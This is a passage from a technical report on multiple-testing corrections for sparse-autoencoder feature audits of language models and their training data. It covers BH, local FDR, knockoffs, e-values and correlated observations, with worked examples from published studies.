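Markov's inequality covers even the worst case, in which false discoveries are rare but occur five at a time. If the tests were independent, false discoveries would mostly occur one at a time. The auditor could then accept an average of nearly two and still have only a 5% chance of five or more, which would require a t-statistic of about 3.8. The weakest of Carlson's 11 discoveries is above that threshold, with a t-statistic of 3.89.

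The procedure guarantees that if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, at most about 5% of the lists would contain five or more false discoveries. This guarantee allows four of these 11 discoveries to be false, which would be 36% of the list.

### Controlling the share that is false

Four false discoveries matter much more in a list of 11 than in a list of 500. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected value of the FDP. EGAP defines it as E[FP/R], where FP is the number of false discoveries, R is the total number of discoveries, and FP/R is counted as zero when R is zero.

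The Benjamini-Hochberg method (BH) uses the bound from the finance example, but looks for the threshold that makes it small enough. If an auditor reports every feature with a p-value of at most t, chance accounts for at most about m × t of them. The estimated share of false discoveries is therefore m × t/R. When t is the k-th smallest p-value, R is k. BH finds the largest k for which

m × p₍ₖ₎ / k ≤ q

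where q is the chosen FDR, and reports the k features with the smallest p-values.

For independent tests, one can prove that BH keeps the FDR at or below q. Suppose the null hypothesis is true for feature i. The feature adds 1/R to the FDP if BH reports it, and nothing otherwise. Let Rᵢ be the number of discoveries BH would make if this feature's p-value were zero. BH reports the feature exactly when its actual p-value is at most qRᵢ/m, and in that case R equals Rᵢ. Since Rᵢ depends only on the other p-values, the probability that BH reports the feature, given those p-values, is qRᵢ/m. Multiplying by 1/Rᵢ gives the feature's expected contribution to the FDP, q/m. Summing over the m₀ true null hypotheses gives q × m₀/m, which is at most q. The proof needs more care when features are correlated, as they are in any SAE.

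Whether a feature passes BH depends on the other features' p-values, unlike with Bonferroni. For example, about two of 65,000 features would have a p-value as low as feature 3518's by chance. If only three features have p-values that low, about two of them should be false, so feature 3518 is probably a false discovery. If 20 features do, still only about two should be false, and feature 3518 passes BH at 10%.

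Carlson did not apply BH to the survey experiment. The last two columns below come from a separate calculation based on the 11 published t-statistics, using two-sided p-values from the normal distribution. The first of these columns shows how many of the 12,005 features would be expected to reach each t-statistic by chance if nothing differed. The second divides that number by the feature's rank.

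| Rank | Label, shortened | t-statistic | Expected by chance | Divided by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | articles linking defunding to violent crime | 5.020 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 2 | the word "article" | 4.803 | 0.02 | 0.9% |
| 3 | mentions of an article | 4.286 | 0.22 | 7.3% |
| 4 | article about defunding and crime | 4.223 | 0.29 | 7.2% |
| 5 | reading an article that influences beliefs | 4.198 | 0.32 | 6.5% |
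| 6 | source claiming that defunding increases crime | 4.103 | 0.49 | 8.2% |
| 7 | prestigious author or institution | 4.045 | 0.63 | 9.0% |
| 8 | article or report content | 3.999 | 0.76 | 9.5% |
| 9 | political discourse on defunding the police | 3.918 | 1.07 | 11.9% |
| 10 | partial or incomplete reading of an article | 3.910 | 1.11 | 11.1% |
| 11 | modal verbs expressing uncertainty | 3.890 | 1.20 | 10.9% |

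BH at 5% reports two features, the same number as Bonferroni. At 10% it reports eight. At 7% it would report five, including ranks 3 and 4, which don't meet the 7% threshold but rank ahead of a fifth feature that does.

The count of eight is a minimum, because the published table stops at a t-statistic of 3.890. If two unlisted features had t-statistics between about 3.872 and 3.890, the count would rise to 13. The count at 5% is less likely to change, since that would require at least 14 unlisted features close to the cutoff.

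Carlson presents three of the 11 features as new insights into how people see the campaigner: the prestigious author, the incomplete reading and the modal verbs. Two of these are the weakest of the 11 discoveries and do not pass BH at 10%. Modal verbs were 13 points less common among participants who saw the first version, and Carlson infers from this that people speculate more when the tweet gives no good reason for joining. That may well be right, but this finding needs a second test more than any of the others.

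### An average over the list

An FDR of 10% applies to the reported discoveries as a group, and some can be more likely to be false than others. In the survey experiment, BH at 10% reports eight features together. The expected number of false discoveries is about 0.02 among the two strongest (1%) and 0.74 among the other six (about 12%).

The *local false discovery rate* is the probability that one particular discovery is false, given its test statistic. Efron and colleagues developed it in 2001 for experiments that measured thousands of genes at once. They treat the z-scores as a mixture of two groups. If π₀ is the share of true null hypotheses, f₀ the density of their z-scores and f the density of all the z-scores, then by Bayes' rule

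local FDR at z = π₀ × f₀(z) / f(z)

An auditor can estimate f from a histogram of all the z-scores, which is one advantage of having thousands of them. The usual choice for f₀ is the standard normal distribution. Setting π₀ to 1 is a cautious choice when most features don't differ.

In the invented audit with 200 real differences, BH at 10% would report about 40 features, 36 of them true and four false. Its threshold is a z-score of about 3.7. A feature with a z-score of 5 has a local FDR below 1%, but one that barely passes the threshold has a local FDR of 23%. A feature that just reaches p = 0.05, which would pass without correction, has a local FDR of 98%.

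A developer who is about to delete training examples because of one feature needs to know the probability that this feature is a false discovery, and the false discovery rate (FDR) of the whole list can badly understate it.

Controlling the FDR across the whole list also doesn't control it within a part that someone picks out. Suppose BH at 10% reports 100 features, 90 of which concern bullet points, headings and length and have tiny p-values. About ten of the 100 may be false, and they could easily be the ten unrelated to formatting. A developer who skips the formatting features to read the more surprising ones might then see only false discoveries. Bonferroni and Holm avoid this problem because they limit the chance of any false discovery in the whole list, and therefore in any part of it.

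The FDR is an average over repeated audits, so the FDP in a single audit can be much higher. If no feature differs, BH at 10% returns an empty list at least 90% of the time, for an FDP of 0, and otherwise returns a list of only false discoveries, for an FDP of 100%.

Carlson therefore also considers *false discovery exceedance*, the probability that the FDP in a single study is above a chosen limit. An auditor can control it using the k-FWER. With R discoveries and k = 5, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most four are false. Adding the next q features to the list adds at most q false discoveries, so the FDP is at most (4 + q)/(R + q) with the same confidence. With eleven discoveries, this bound is above 10% for any q.

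### How the counts vary between experiments

In a later draft from 2026, Carlson repeats the survey analysis with a different SAE and sets aside 15% of the responses to check the labels. The new analysis tests 4,697 features on the remaining 879 responses. FWER control now gives five discoveries instead of two, and 5-FWER control gives 15 instead of 11. A feature for academic credentials rises by nearly 10 points, which fits the earlier finding about prestigious authors, although the two analyses share most of their responses. Carlson no longer mentions modal verbs or incomplete reading in the discussion.

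The draft adds three experiments. In one, participants read an expert's account that blamed inflation on pent-up demand, then explained inflation in their own words the next day. In another, participants read a news article of their choice about inflation. The third compares emails that professionals wrote with and without access to ChatGPT. The last column below shows four false discoveries as a share of the longer list.

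| Experiment | Texts | Features | Discoveries, FWER | Discoveries, 5-FWER | Four as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police campaign | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| Expert's account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 2% |
| News article on inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 24% |
| Emails with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 | 3% |

The email experiment has the fewest texts but the second-longest lists of discoveries, because ChatGPT changed the emails so much that 138 of them were enough. Three features responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". When effects are this large, even FWER control leaves many discoveries. The relaxed method makes the most difference for the news articles, where none of the three FWER discoveries had a label that passed Carlson's accuracy check.

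The same setting, k = 5 at 5%, gives a strong guarantee for the expert's account and a weak one for the police campaign. For the expert's account, the auditor could add the next 13 features and still be 95% confident that no more than 10% of the list is false.

An auditor who tries several values of k and keeps the list they like best would weaken the guarantee. Carlson recommends fixing k in advance, or fixing a short set such as 1, 5 and 10 and reporting the smallest value at which each discovery appears. Because the proof covers only small values of k, he also suggests a placebo test. The researcher assigns the texts to the two groups at random, so that every discovery is false, and checks that the method doesn't report more discoveries than it should. For the police campaign, the method passed this test even with k above 1,700.

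### A strict correction and a misleading feature

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used Holm in a search for the causes of a model's mistakes. The researchers gave the small language model GPT-2 300 sentences in which one person hands something to another. In a typical sentence, John and Mary went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. The researchers compared the activity of 24,576 SAE features between the sentences it got right and those it got wrong, and 146 features passed Holm at 5%.

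They preferred Holm to BH because a person would read each significant feature against its label, and they wanted a stricter standard than BH provides. This makes sense if reading takes a lot of time or readers are easily persuaded by a good label. It is less convincing for an audit that looks for harmful training examples, because a reader can discard a false lead in a few minutes, but nobody will look at a real problem that missed the threshold.

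Holm's advantage over Bonferroni was negligible here. After 145 discoveries, Holm's threshold had risen by only 0.6%, from 0.00000203 to 0.00000205. BH at 5% would have used a threshold at least 146 times as high as Bonferroni's.

The strongest feature was about 56 times as active on average in the failed sentences as in the others, with a Cohen's d of 2.93. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys, but in this dataset it responded almost only to the phrase "the keys". Keys were the object being handed over in 45 of the sentences, and GPT-2 failed on 93% of those and 7.5% of the rest. These results don't establish that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and then loses track of who receives them, although the label suggests it.

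To test this, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature, removing its contribution from the model's activations at every token, and ran the 45 sentences again. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. It fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The failures might depend on several features together, or on something earlier in the model.

The claim of a difference was true, so a stricter correction would not have helped. When the researchers generated new sentences with four other random seeds, GPT-2 again failed on at least 75% of those about keys, but the feature they had first reported did not top the list in any of the four runs. A simple classifier predicted the failures as well from the model's raw activations as from the 100 strongest features.

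Many of the 146 features counted as discoveries had probably been responding to the same two words. When the researchers left out the sentences about keys, only five features passed the Holm correction, although part of the drop is due to lower power, since just 19 failures remained.

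## Correcting for related features and open-ended searches

SAEs normally contain groups of related features, like the ones that probably all responded to "the keys" in GPT-2. Topics occur together, so a response about policing also tends to activate features for crime, courts and newspapers. SAEs also spread a single concept over many features, with one for "Great question!" and another for compliments in general, for example.

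When features are related, so are their test results. In the audit of feature 3518, each pair contributed +1, 0 or −1 to each feature. If someone had assigned the marks at random, the correlation between the z-scores of features i and j would be

Σ dᵢdⱼ / √(Σ dᵢ² × Σ dⱼ²)

where dᵢ is the contribution to feature i and the sums run over all pairs. If the two features never separate the same pair, the correlation is 0. If they always separate the same pairs in the same direction, it is 1, and any lucky imbalance in one shows up in the other as well.

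### What happens to the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee

Correlation between features makes false discoveries cluster in some audits, but it doesn't change their expected number at a fixed threshold. Suppose an audit tests 1,000 features with no real difference at p < 0.05. If the features are independent, about 50 pass each time. If they are all copies of one another, none pass in 95% of audits and all 1,000 pass in the other 5%.

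BH's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or meet a condition called positive regression dependence (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS means that when the p-value of a true null hypothesis is higher, the other p-values tend to be higher too. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes this condition as quite restrictive and notes that researchers often use BH without it. There is no particular reason to expect an audit to satisfy it. Features for formal and informal tone move in opposite directions, and auditors use two-sided tests because a feature could differ in either direction.

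*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) shows that BH can exceed its target FDR in two-sided tests of correlated, normally distributed statistics. In the paper's counterexample, which GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes, BH with a 1% target has an FDR above 1.04%. For about twenty years, statisticians had widely believed that BH controlled the FDR in such tests, however correlated the statistics were.

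That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed worse cases, in which the FDR is about 6.3% at a nominal 5% and 12.1% at a nominal 10%. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper limit on the FDR that doesn't depend on the number of tests. At a nominal 10% the limit is 63%, so it offers little reassurance at the levels auditors use.

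These worst cases require unusual arrangements of real and null effects. For ordinary data, the bigger problem is that the proportion of false discoveries in a single list can differ greatly from the average. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) simulated 10,000 tests in which 90% of the null hypotheses were true, and applied BH at a 10% level. With independent tests, the false discovery proportion averaged 9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between tests, the average was still 9%, but the standard deviation was 5.2 points, so a single list could easily be 4% or 14% false.

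Small blocks of near-duplicate features should cause less trouble than this. If 12,005 features came in blocks of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 inside each block and none between blocks, the typical (root-mean-square) correlation between pairs of features would be only about 0.025. Something that affects thousands of features at once, such as response length, could cause more trouble.

An auditor can partly check for this, because noise that affects many features also changes the spread of the z-scores. Sun used that spread to estimate the false discovery proportion of each list, and across 1,000 realistic datasets the estimates correlated at 0.96 with the true proportions. But Sun's theory assumes that BH rejects a sizeable fraction of the hypotheses, so it is of little use for an audit with 11 discoveries among 12,005 features.

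### The price of a guarantee under any dependence

In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH controls the FDR under any dependence at all if the auditor first divides the target by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

where m is the number of tests. For 12,005 tests this sum is 9.97, so an auditor who wants an FDR of 10% has to run BH at 1%.

In Carlson's survey experiment, BH at 10% reported eight features. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction reduces that to two, and to none at a target of 5%, although Bonferroni at 5% still reports two. Bonferroni can report more features because it compares every p-value with α/m, while the corrected method compares the k-th smallest with about k/10 of α/m. The corrected method is more lenient only from the tenth discovery onwards.

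Wei's limit also guarantees that running BH at 0.75% keeps the FDR to at most 10% for any number of normally distributed tests. This is less strict than the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction once there are more than about 330,000 tests. Goodfire's 416,768 combinations are just past that point, so the gain would be negligible.

For most audits, this correction doesn't seem worth using. It protects against relationships between features that may never occur in an SAE, and the auditor has the data to measure how the features are related.

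### Ten features, one concept

Even a perfectly controlled FDR can mislead a developer who groups related features into a single finding. Suppose an audit reports twelve features. Ten are real and all concern flattery, while the other two, labelled "nautical vocabulary" and "distrust of doctors", are false. Only 17% of the features are false, but the developer sees three findings about the data, and two of them (67%) are false.

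The duplicates also make it easier for false features to pass. With 65,000 tests and BH at 10%, a second discovery needs a p-value below about 0.000003. If ten features for flattery have already passed, the eleventh discovery needs a p-value below about 0.000017, so the threshold for a false feature unrelated to flattery is more than five times as lenient.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) produced something similar on purpose in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their pipeline compares a model before and after a change. One language model reads sample responses and proposes a difference between the two versions, and another tries to use that description to tell which version wrote a new response. To check the pipeline, the researchers told a model to adopt a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism, and looked for differences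 on 35 unrelated topics. On average, 34.6 of the 35 proposed differences passed BH at 5%, even though the researchers had made only one deliberate change. A judge model matched the description to the persona for about 65% of the topics, and many of the other descriptions covered related traits less precisely.

Pope and colleagues then group descriptions that lead to similar guesses and show the reader a few representatives from each group. This makes the list much easier to read, but the FDR guarantee still applies to the original descriptions, not to the groups. If the developer grouped the twelve features above after the test, they would still have the same three concepts, two of them false.

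To control the false discovery rate over concepts, the auditor has to group the features before looking at the marks and then test each group once. The 814 feature groups that Bhalla and colleagues built would work for this. Running BH on the group p-values would control the expected share of false discoveries among the groups it flags, which is much closer to what the developer wants to know.

The choice of test for each group affects whether a single strong feature is detected. Averaging feature 3518, which has a p-value of 0.00003, with 19 unrelated features that show no difference gives a group p-value of about 0.35. The Simes test is better at detecting a feature like this. It sorts the group's p-values, multiplies the k-th smallest by 20/k and takes the lowest result, which here is 20 × 0.00003, or 0.0006. With 814 groups, a p-value of 0.0006 would pass BH at 10% if at least four other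 groups had p-values at least as low. Wei proved that, for two-sided normal tests, correlation within a group can raise the Simes test's false positive rate to at most 2.7 times its intended level.

A significant result for a group of features shows only that at least one of them differs, and the auditor still has to find out which. The groups also have to match the developer's concepts, and no statistical test can determine whether praise for a question and agreement with a false claim are one concept or two.

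### Swapping the marks

An auditor can account for related features without modelling the relationships at all. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described the general method in 1993. For preference pairs it works as follows:

1. Compute the z-score of every feature with the real marks.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the chosen and rejected marks, which reverses that pair's contribution to *every* feature.
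3. Recompute all the z-scores and record only the largest, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Report each feature whose real z-score exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

In the pair about stale bread, a swap moves "Great question!" to the rejected side, along with the exclamation mark, the warm tone and everything else in the chosen response. The features stay related to each other exactly as they are in the real texts, and only their connection with the chosen and rejected marks disappears.

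The method controls the FWER even when some features really differ. A false discovery happens only if a null feature, meaning one that doesn't really differ, exceeds the threshold. If the marks are random with respect to the null features, their largest real z-score behaves like their largest z-score after a swap. The recorded maximum covers all the features, so it is at least as large as the maximum over the null ones, and the probability of a false discovery is at most about 5%.

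The gain over Bonferroni comes from duplicate features. For 12,005 independent features, the threshold is a z-score of about 4.6. If the same 12,005 consisted of about 1,200 sets of ten identical features, the maximum would be taken over only about 1,200 independent values, and the threshold would fall to about 4.1, while Bonferroni's would stay at about 4.6. Feature 3518 would probably still fail, because its p-value would pass only if the 65,000 features behaved like fewer than about 1,700 independent ones.

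If a feature separates n pairs, its z-score can't exceed √n, even when all n favour the chosen response, so a rare feature can't exceed 4.6 unless it separates at least 22 pairs. Recording the smallest p-value in each round instead of the largest z-score treats rare and common features more fairly, but a feature that separates ten pairs still can't pass the threshold.

The same swaps can estimate the FDR. The auditor picks a threshold, counts the features that exceed it after each round of swaps, and divides the average count by the number found with the real marks. The individual counts also show how far a single round can stray from the average. Suppose 40 features pass with the real marks, and the swapped data produce two on average but more than 30 in one round out of twenty. The estimated FDR is 5%, but that one round shows that luck could have produced most of the list.

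Swapping takes little extra compute because it reuses the auditor's existing activations, and it would be a sensible default for preference data. However, it can't separate praise from anything that accompanies it, such as length, because a swap moves both together.

### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs address part of that problem by testing a different null hypothesis, which is that a feature adds no information about the marks once all the other features are known. If praise is associated with the marks only because praising responses contain more exclamation marks, and the SAE has a feature for exclamation marks, then the null hypothesis for praise is true.

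The method builds a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the procedure creates them without looking at the marks. A classifier then sees all the originals and all the copies, and each original competes with its own copy:

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

For a null feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of features with W below −t estimates how many false ones lie above t. The usual rule, called knockoff+, takes the smallest t for which

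(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports every feature with W of at least t. This controls the FDR at q, provided that the copies are good enough that exchanging any original with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features for one layer of the small model Pythia-70M. Estimating how they all correlate would require more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target of 10%, the method selected 129 of these, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

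Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the activations followed a multivariate normal distribution, but SAE activations don't. One of the strongest selected features, number 26371, was active on 5.2% of the sentences and had an average activation of 0.161 across all sentences, so it averaged about 3.1 when active. Its activation is never negative, but a normal distribution with the same mean and spread would be below zero at least 40% of the time.

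The copies contain normally distributed noise, so they are almost never exactly zero, while feature 26371 is zero on 95% of sentences. Counting zeros is enough to tell the original from its copy, so exchanging them changes the joint distribution. This is true even of the most frequently active of the ten strongest features, which is zero on about a quarter of the sentences.

So the proof of a 10% FDR doesn't apply to the 129 features. The true rate could still be close to 10%, since the classifier may depend mostly on averages and correlations, which the copies roughly match. One could check by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a known set of 50 features, and counting how many of the other 462 the method selects. Enkhbayar reports results from a single random seed, so it is unclear how many of the 129 would be selected again with a new set of copies.

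Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features "represent noise or spurious correlations", but a feature can fail the knockoff test for other reasons. If two features always occur together, neither adds information once the other is known, so the null hypothesis is true for both, even when the concept they share determines every label. This makes knockoffs awkward to use with an SAE that splits concepts across several features. Enkhbayar suggests selecting groups of features first and then looking within them, which would help.

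### Audits that keep growing

So far this report has assumed a fixed list of hypotheses and a fixed dataset, but in many audits both change as the auditor works. The auditor tests some features, notices something odd, tests a few more, adds another batch of data and stops when the results seem clear. Ordinary p-values aren't valid under this procedure. If an auditor tests a null feature after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false discovery is about 19%.

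An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that remains valid if the auditor stops early. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be seen as the final total from a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 and bets 10% of the current total on each pair that feature 3518 separates. If the feature is on the chosen side, the total is multiplied by 1.1, and otherwise by 0.9. If the marks are random, each bet is fair and the expected final total is $1.

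Feature 3518 appeared on the chosen side 620 times and on the rejected side 480 times, so the final total is

1.1⁶²⁰ × 0.9⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 5,000

In a fair game, the probability of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1/20, however long the auditor plays. The auditor may therefore check the balance after every pair and stop at any time.

The e-BH procedure uses e-values to keep the FDR at or below α under any dependence between features. With K hypotheses, it finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kα), and reports the top k. If it reports R features, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times that e-value. The false discovery proportion is the number of false discoveries times 1/R, so it is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses. There are at most K of these e-values, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the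 FDR is at most α. Independence isn't needed because expectations add whether or not the features are related.

This flexibility reduces power. With 65,000 features and a 10% false discovery rate, feature 3518 would pass BH if 20 features had p-values as low as its own. It would pass e-BH only if about 130 features had e-values of 5,000 or more. Converting an existing p-value to an e-value loses even more power. A standard formula is κp^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.00003 becomes an e-value of only 91.

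### Google DeepMind's test of open-ended searches

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often open-ended searches produce false discoveries. A language model proposes patterns in a target model's behaviour, rather than in a dataset, and the researchers check whether each pattern holds.

In two of the five tasks, the target model wrote text. One search looked for dishes whose recipes came out longer in French than in English, and the other looked for prompts that produced no hedging words. In the remaining three tasks, the target model made images, and the searches looked for unexpected cat colours, a surplus of right-handed people, and patterns that the model could reflect correctly.

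Nobody has a complete list of a model's real patterns, so the researchers tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. They estimated the FDR from the p-values and counted a pattern as a true discovery if its p-value was 0.05 or lower. A weak but real pattern can miss that cutoff.

Without a statistical test, five search methods had false discovery rates (FDRs) of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. The simplest method asked the target model about its own habits, and the most elaborate used an agent that kept a research log. The researchers then used half of each method's query budget to test its proposals with e-BH at a target FDR of 10%. The table gives averages for the text tasks.

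| Search method | FDR | FDR with e-BH | True discoveries | True discoveries with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 93% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fixed set of probes | 70% | 2% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Repeated probes | 63% | 2% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive edge cases | 45% | under 1% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Agent with research log | 27% | 2% | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Across all tasks, e-BH lost 36% of the true discoveries. The FDR on text fell far below the 10% target, which suggests the method was stricter than it needed to be. On images, the FDR stayed above 10% for some searches, and the researchers suspect some proposed patterns were too vague to test properly.

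These error rates depend heavily on which model runs the search. On the recipe task, the adaptive search had an FDR of 83% with a Gemini model, 75% with a GPT model and 8% with a Claude model. An auditor therefore can't assume that a search method's reported reliability will hold with a different model.

Part of the lost power comes from having to fix K in advance. If the budget allows 200 hypotheses but the search tests only 50, the e-BH threshold is still based on 200, which makes it four times as high as it would be for 50. Using 50 instead would be unsafe, because the search might have stopped adding hypotheses just after a lucky result.

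Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, limits the information that can influence the search. In one version, the searching model is told only whether each e-value is low, medium or high, and is never shown the target's outputs. Each hypothesis gets at most three rounds of testing and is removed from the search early if its e-value reaches 50. These limits let the researchers bound how much luck can affect the number of hypotheses and use the actual number at the end.

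Compared with a similar adaptive search that fixed K in advance, DISCO raised the average number of true discoveries from 4.39 to 7.11 on text and from 4.11 to 6.92 on images, with FDRs of 1% or less. The gain varied by task, and on the reflection task the two methods averaged 1.05 and 1.00 true discoveries.

A third adaptive search tested each hypothesis without correcting for the number of tests, and did about as well. It made 7.86 true discoveries on text, with an FDR of 1%. Apparently most of the patterns it pursued were real, so a correction would have had few false discoveries to remove. In a simulation where real effects were scarce, the same uncorrected approach exceeded its target FDR. A search through 65,000 features for a few odd behaviours is probably more like the simulation.

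These methods take some planning when applied to training data because a dataset is finite, whereas a model can always produce new outputs. The auditor would have to set some pairs aside and test each hypothesis only on pairs that were not used to form it. They can test several hypotheses on the same pairs, since e-BH allows any dependence between the hypotheses' e-values.

### E-values from ablations, and tests that never end

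In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applies e-BH directly to SAE features. For each feature, Khera runs the model with and without it on the same inputs and bets that removing it has an effect. The null hypothesis is that the model does not need the feature, so the test is closer to the training-effect claim than to the difference claim.

When tested on GPT-2 small and the task of working out who receives an object, the method found six features among 89 candidates at the 5% level. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. On an artificial task with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs. But if a concept is split between two features, the model may still perform the task with only one of them, so the test could miss both.

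Khera also tried knockoffs with a normal distribution on the same 89 candidates, but this selected none of them. One reason may be that a normal distribution fits sparse activations poorly. Another could be the knockoff+ rule, if Khera used it. The numerator is never below 1, so at a target of 5% the rule must report either no features or at least 20, and could not have returned a list of six.

A developer who receives new data every month and filters it immediately has to decide on each hypothesis before knowing the next ones. *Online* methods are designed for such cases. SAFFRON, which Ramdas and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives the auditor an error budget. A hypothesis with a large p-value uses up some of the budget, one with a small p-value uses none, and a discovery restores some. SAFFRON adjusts each new threshold to keep the estimated FDR below the target, and never revises an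 earlier decision.

During the search, Pope and colleagues use SAFFRON to decide which findings count towards a regular summary. After every ten provisional findings, a language model summarises the themes so far, and the pipeline prompts the hypothesis generator to look for something else. For the final list, the researchers return to BH at 5%, which they can do because they have all the p-values by then.

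The length of the final list depends on how much the model was changed. When the researchers compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed on prompts about personality and values. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 passed on the same prompts. On prompts that ask the model to complete a Wikipedia sentence, an average of ten out of 50 passed, mostly because the altered model's completions were vaguer or less accurate.

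## When the p-values themselves are wrong

Bonferroni, Holm and BH all assume the p-values are valid. If the formula used to compute them understates the noise, features that don't really differ will produce small p-values too often, and correcting for the number of tests won't fix that.

At the strict thresholds that audits use, a small error in the standard error causes a large error in the p-value. Suppose the true standard error is 1.5 times the one the auditor calculates. With 65,000 features, Bonferroni requires a z-score of about 4.9, but a calculated z-score of 4.9 is really 3.3. If no feature differs, the audit will make about 64 false discoveries on average instead of 0.05.

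### Tokens are not independent observations

Tokens in the same response resemble each other. A response that mentions bread once, for example, will probably mention it again. An auditor with 10,000 preference pairs and 500 tokens per response therefore has 10 million tokens but fewer independent observations.

Suppose m tokens each have variance s², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is ms² plus m(m − 1)ρs², so the variance of their average is

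(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which is 1 for independent tokens. With 500 tokens and ρ = 0.05, it is about 26, so the 10 million tokens are equivalent to about 385,000 independent ones.

An auditor who treats tokens from the same response as independent understates the standard error by a factor of √26, or about 5. About 70% of features with no real difference will then have p-values below 0.05, and a third will remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 65,000 tests. Longer responses barely help, because with a within-response correlation of ρ = 0.05, a response can never provide more information than 1/ρ, or 20, independent tokens.

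Biologists made the same mistake when they began to measure gene activity in single cells. An experiment can include thousands of cells from only a few animals, and cells from one animal resemble each other. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier et al., 2021) compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets for which laboratories had also measured the same kind of cells in bulk, which provided an independent check. The six best methods all added up the measurements from each animal's or patient's cells before testing. The same software lost its advantage when it was run on individual cells instead.

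They also randomly split samples from untreated subjects into two groups and looked for differences. Methods that counted each cell as an observation reported hundreds of genes as different between the groups. In simulations, adding subjects reduced the number of false discoveries, but adding cells increased it. They then used a separate laboratory technique to check genes that only one kind of method had linked to spinal cord injury in mice. This confirmed five of the six genes from the analysis by animal, but only three of the 13 from the analysis by cell.

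A statistician can also keep the individual cells and model the variation between subjects with a mixed model. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* found that this also reduces false discoveries, but that adding up the cells works better overall.

The preference audits described earlier pool the tokens into one value per response, which avoids the worst of this problem. But the preference pairs can also be correlated. Suppose 500 annotators marked 20 pairs each, and those who like praise tend to reward it every time. If the correlation between one annotator's pairs is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Feature 3518's z-score then falls from 4.2 to 3.0, and its p-value rises from 0.00003 to about 0.0025. Pairs that share a prompt, a template or a source can inflate z-scores in the same way.

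The remedy is to average each annotator's marks and test the 500 averages. In a swap test, the auditor would toss one coin per annotator to decide whether to swap all of that person's marks. The right unit depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to know whether new annotators would reward praise has to treat each annotator as one observation, because 20 marks from one person who likes praise are weak evidence about anyone else.

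### Brain scans of people doing nothing

A p-value can also be wrong because its formula assumes an incorrect model of the noise. Brain-imaging researchers discovered this problem in a method for finding clusters of active voxels. They use clusters because testing voxels one at a time has low power. The analyst first keeps every voxel whose p-value is below a lenient threshold, such as 0.01, and then tests whether any cluster of neighbouring voxels that remain is larger than chance would produce. The software uses a mathematical model of the noise to calculate how large clusters should be by chance.

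In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested this model on scans of healthy people resting. They invented a task schedule, such as ten seconds on and ten seconds off, drew random groups of people, and analysed their scans as if they had performed the task. They ran 3 million such analyses with the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. Since nobody had performed a task, about 5% of the analyses should have found an effect at a family-wise error rate of 5%.

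Tests of single voxels had error rates at or below 5%, but cluster tests with the 0.01 threshold had much higher rates. For one comparison of two groups, with 20 people in total, the rate was 13–20% in SPM, 14–18% in FSL and 23–31% in AFNI, depending on the invented task. The highest rate in any setting was 70%. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson agreed in their *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017) that highlighting this figure had given too pessimistic a view. A stricter threshold of 0.001 brought the rates much closer to 5%.

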